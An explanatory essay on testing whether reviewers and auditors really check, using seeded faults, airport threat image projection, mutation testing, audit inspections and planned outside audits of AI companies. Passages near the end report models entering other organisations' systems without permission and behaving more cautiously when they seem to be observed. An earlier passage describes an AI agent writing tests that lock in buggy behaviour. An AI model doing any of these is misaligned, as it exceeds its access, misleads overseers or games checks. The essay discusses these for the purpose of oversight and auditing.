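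This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Review time is especially vulnerable because faking it takes less effort than doing the work. Faking a comment takes slightly more effort, but a reviewer can comment on the spelling without following the code. The target also wastes the time of careful reviewers, who may need only a minute for a one-line change and may have nothing to say about it.

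Activity records are still useful if managers don't reward or punish people based on them. They take almost no effort to read, and a log of 400 approvals in an hour is a good reason to repeat some of those checks.

### Recordings, repeated checks and later failures

Recordings are harder to fake because the person has to perform the check, or at least act it out. The flight recorder at Bedford and the cameras in Copenhagen's operating theatre both revealed omissions that no paperwork had shown. But a recording captures only what is visible or audible, so it can't show whether a nurse who looked at a label for three seconds actually read the concentration.

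Repeating the check directly tests whether the approvals were correct, but it takes a surprising amount of work when faults are rare. Paul approved 990 payment requests, about ten of them faulty. If a second person examines 30 of the 990 at random, she has about a 27% chance of finding at least one faulty request. To have a 95% chance, she would have to examine about 255, assuming she never misses a fault. She also has to work independently of Paul.

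The advantage of later failures over all other evidence is that the faults are real. An investigator can take each faulty refund that customers reported last year, find the approval that let it through, and see what the approver claimed to have checked. But the evidence arrives late, and many faults are never discovered. A low number of failures may also mean only that faults were rare, as they were on the Bedford crew's earlier take-offs.

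### Threat image projection at airports

Seeded faults avoid the wait, because the auditor supplies the faults and knows where they are. Airports have used them for decades. X-ray screeners have a few seconds to decide whether a bag needs a search. Most will never see a real bomb, so their ordinary work can't show whether they would recognise one.

With *threat image projection* (TIP), software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial, and the screener examines the bag again without it. If the screener lets the bag pass, the software displays a message that they missed the threat. The software adds up each screener's hits and misses over time.

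Threat image projection (TIP) is a good source of data about screeners. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used an airport's TIP records to study fatigue and found that detection got worse during longer stints at the screen when bags arrived quickly. But Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) warned that an individual screener's score is reliable only after enough images, which can take months to accumulate.

It is much less clear whether TIP makes screeners better at finding real threats. It gives them practice and feedback and makes threats seem less rare, which should help. But an airport that switches it on for everyone has no comparison group. TIP may also make threats seem only slightly less rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested newly trained American screeners, who missed more threats when 5% of the bags contained one than when half did. An airport can't insert fake threats into half of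 its bags without stopping the queue, so TIP probably leaves much of this problem in place.

TIP also tests only the X-ray part of the checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests involved body scanners and hand searches as well as X-rays, so the result isn't comparable with a TIP score. A screener could have an excellent TIP score at an airport that fails nearly every undercover test.

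### What 30 out of 30 can prove

Suppose that an auditor hides 30 faults among a reviewer's ordinary work and the reviewer catches them all. Her detection rate might be 100%, or she might have been lucky. If her true detection rate is *d* and she catches or misses each fault independently, the chance of catching all *n* seeded faults is:

*d*ⁿ

With a detection rate of 80%, she would catch all 30 only about once in 800 tests (0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.0012), so we can practically rule that rate out. With a rate of 90%, she would catch all 30 about 4% of the time. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. Solving *d*³⁰ = 0.05 gives 0.905, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that her detection rate is at least about 90%.

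There is a handy shortcut, often called the rule of three: after *n* catches and no misses, the lower limit is roughly 1 − 3/*n*. The exact figures are:

| Seeded faults, all caught | Lower limit of the detection rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If the reviewer catches only 29 of the 30 seeds, the lower limit falls to about 85%. To support the claim of 90% despite one miss, the auditor would have needed 46 seeds. Small tests are also risky when an organisation has many reviewers. Among 100 reviewers who each catch 80% of faults, about 11 would get a perfect score on a test with ten seeds.

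Seeded faults can also help estimate the base rate, which the approval log in the first section couldn't supply. Suppose a reviewer catches 24 of 30 seeded faults, or 80%, and also finds eight real ones. If she is as good at finding real faults as seeded ones, the eight are about 80% of the real faults, so there were about ten and she missed about two. The estimate is rough with such small numbers, but it is better than assuming she found them all.

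### Whether the seeds resemble real faults

These calculations assume that the seeded faults are about as hard to find as the real ones. An auditor at Citibank could have seeded 30 payments with mistyped amounts or wrong account numbers, and the three approvers might have caught every one. Their perfect score would not have shown whether they could catch an error in the FRONT and FUND fields, because the auditor, like the approvers, would not have thought of those fields.

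If the seeds represent only some kinds of fault, the score supports a lower detection rate for real faults overall. For example, if 70% of real faults are of the kinds seeded, a score of 30 out of 30 supports a detection rate of only 0.7 × 0.905, or about 63%, because the reviewer might miss every fault of the kinds nobody thought to include.

The best faults to plant are probably real ones from the past, especially those that checkers missed. Evans and colleagues did this when they slipped old mammograms into the radiologists' workload. Using past faults leaves out those that nobody has discovered, and a fault that people have discussed at length may be easier to recognise than it was the first time.

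Seeding can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Reviewers who know about the seeds may read more carefully, which is good for the organisation but inflates the score if the test lasts only a week. Adding many faults also makes them easier to find because they are less rare. A permanent programme with few seeds avoids most of this but takes longer to produce a result. The auditor should also count how often people reject sound items.

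### When a seeded fault escapes

If a reviewer misses a seeded fault and approves it, something else has to stop it. In January 2010, Slovak police hid real explosives in passengers' luggage at Poprad airport to test sniffer dogs. They forgot to remove one sample, and an unsuspecting passenger flew to Dublin with about 90 grams of explosive in his bag. Irish police arrested him a few days later and released him after the Slovak authorities explained.

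TIP carries no such risk because the bomb exists only on the screen, and the planted command in the Claude Code test was harmless for the same reason. When the fault has to be in the item itself, a separate system should keep a list of the seeded items and block them at the last step, whatever the reviewer decides. A seeded payment could also go to a dummy account inside the bank, so that it would do no harm if the block failed.

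Somebody with authority over the system also needs to have agreed to a test that uses seeded flaws, though reviewers don't need to know which items are seeded. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel to find out whether reviewers would notice. They said they had intervened before any of the flaws could enter the kernel, but they hadn't asked for anyone's consent. When the project became widely known in 2021, a leading maintainer banned contributions from the university, and volunteers had to re-examine hundreds of its earlier patches.

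### Mutation testing for software tests

Programmers can seed faults far more easily when the checker is a set of automated tests. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests catch a mutant if at least one of them fails, and the share of mutants they catch is the *mutation score*.

In the earlier example of the shop's refund software, suppose that the only test requests a refund of part of a payment and never checks the amount. The tool might produce these mutants:

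| Change to the program | Result of the existing test | Test that would catch the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pay twice the requested refund | Passes | Compare the amount paid out with the request |
| Remove the upper limit on refunds | Passes | Request more than the customer paid |
| Refuse a refund equal to the full payment | Passes | Request the full amount |

The mutation score is 0%. *Code coverage*, a more common measure, is the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. It could be near 100% here, since the one refund may run almost every line even though nothing checks the result.

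Running the tests on thousands of altered copies of a program, called mutants, used to be too slow for large programs. Google reduced the burden by showing programmers a few mutants at a time in the code they were already reviewing. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants at Google and found that programmers who saw them wrote more tests and left fewer mutants uncaught. Some effort is always wasted on mutants that don't change what the program does, since no test can catch them.

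Mutants also have to resemble real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 357 real faults from five programs. For 73% of them, the tests that exposed the real fault also caught at least one extra mutant. Another 17% had no counterpart among the mutants, often because the programmer had chosen the wrong method. But Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) found only a weak link between mutation score and finding real faults when they compared sets of tests of the same size.

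Tests can also get a high mutation score when the results they expect are wrong. If the shop's program already refunds double and an AI agent writes a test that expects whatever the program currently does, the test will fail after nearly any change, including the fix. The score measures whether tests fail when the code changes, so someone still has to check that the expected answers are right.

### Reports of tests that may not have happened

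Companies often rely on audits they never see in detail. A business choosing an online software supplier may ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls over security and similar matters. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

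In March 2026, TechCrunch reported on an anonymous post that accused Delve, an American start-up that automates compliance work, of misleading hundreds of customers. The post alleged that Delve supplied fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never took place, and that it drafted conclusions for auditors, who then rubber-stamped them. Delve called the post misleading and said that it provides templates and software, while independent, licensed auditors issue the reports.

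If an auditor did sign conclusions that the client's software supplier had drafted, the audit would be a primed check, even if the report described many tests. To investigate whether this happened, someone could ask the auditor for the dated results of a few named tests and the names of the staff who ran them. This would not require judging any company's security.

Regulators have found similar conduct in financial auditing. In May 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) shut down the accounting firm BF Borgers, whose work had gone into more than 1,500 company filings. According to the SEC, the firm's staff copied the previous year's audit papers, changed the dates and passed them off as new, and they documented planning meetings that never took place. Investigators could disprove the records because they were detailed, but the detail had not prevented the fraud.

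### How inspectors check the auditors

The PCAOB, which the SEC oversees, inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and smaller ones once every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff who did the work.

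The most serious findings, in Part I.A of the inspection report, concern audits in which the firm had not obtained enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion on the accounts or on the company's financial controls. This is close to the idea of nominal approval, because inspectors are judging whether the work could support the signature. PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's financial statements are materially wrong, unless the audit opinion itself was incorrect.

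The share of inspected audits with such deficiencies has recently fallen sharply at the four largest firms, the Big Four:

| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) gives 2025 rates of 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. Each rate is based on a small number of audits. KPMG's comes from eight audits out of 64, and PCAOB (2026) listed three of Deloitte's 64. EY also had three of 64, down from 18 a year earlier. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that EY's three involved the testing of revenue, income taxes and insurance liabilities. The fall from 18 to three is too large to be due to chance if the inspectors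 chose similar audits and looked equally hard.

That condition is difficult to verify. The reported rate depends on the true share of deficient audits and on the inspectors' own detection rate:

reported rate = share of audits that are deficient × inspectors' detection rate

If inspectors catch 80% of deficient audits, a reported rate of 26% means that 32.5% were deficient. The reported rate would fall to 8% if the true share dropped to 10%, or if the true share stayed the same but inspectors caught only a quarter of the deficient audits.

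CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) notes that improvement would normally slow as the rate approaches zero, but here it sped up. The regulator was also under political pressure. Ellis (2026), in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*, notes that its leadership has been replaced and its budget cut in the past year. In 2025, the PCAOB completed 28 enforcement actions over audits before its chair left in July and five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. But enforcement is separate from inspection, so these counts are only indirect evidence of how closely inspectors read the files.

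Real improvement at the largest firms seems likely to explain at least part of the fall in deficiency rates, but the published rates can't show how much. The decline began in 2024, before the change of leadership, and it extended beyond the Big Four. PCAOB reported that the deficiency rate for all inspected firms fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024. In 2025, inspectors still found deficiencies in 34% of the BDO audits they examined and 33% of Grant Thornton's. Those figures should have collapsed as well if inspectors had stopped looking hard altogether.

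The rates also don't describe a firm's audits as a whole, because the PCAOB picks many of the audits it inspects for their risk. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) cautions that inspection findings aren't meant to assess a firm comprehensively. The Center represents the auditing profession and has an interest in that reading, but the point about sampling is sound. To check its own inspectors' work, the PCAOB could have a second team repeat a random sample of inspections without seeing the first team's findings.

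### The AI companies' outside auditors

AI companies are about to hire outside auditors without most of these mechanisms. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord's four layers: companies set up internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a board committee oversees it all.

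Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and its board committee can review compliance in January before the auditor has tested anything.

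Very little is known about how thorough the audits must be. The accord's clause on auditors, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, calls for independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". It specifies no method, sample size or level of assurance. An auditor might satisfy the clause by reading a company's policies and interviewing two managers, or by spending months trying to defeat its monitoring.

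The phrase "as intended" also lets the company set the standard. If a company intends its monitoring to catch only a model's crudest attempts to break into other systems, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works as intended. The minimum standards due in January may limit this discretion, depending on what they contain. The auditors will be under contract a month before that deadline.

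Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor who helped design the controls could then assess them, much as the inspector at Air Midwest inspected work he had supervised. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does omit what she lists. Nobody outside the companies can enforce the commitments either. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

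Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is no standard for a rigorous AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told him that auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside the company, with access similar to its own risk teams' and the right to publish their findings. Chiodo and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards worried that evaluators who work alongside the staff would become too friendly with them to criticise them.

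Seeded faults would suit this work. An auditor could have a model in a sealed test environment try to reach an outside system, then count how often the company's monitors raise the alarm and how often its staff respond. The auditor could base some of these attempts on past incidents. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own. The auditor could also trace each of those cases to the control that should have stopped it.

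Realistic attempts are harder to stage with AI than with payments, because the model may react to being tested. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but changed who they appeared to be talking to. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An auditor could therefore see better behaviour than ordinary users do. Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it has no indication that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. An audit could use samples of ordinary use to see how the model normally behaves, and staged attempts to test whether the monitors would catch something rare.

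Under the accord, each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board. Customers and regulators will be able to tell a thorough audit from a nominal one only if the companies also publish what the auditors tested, how many of the staged attempts the monitors caught, and which systems the auditors were not allowed to examine.
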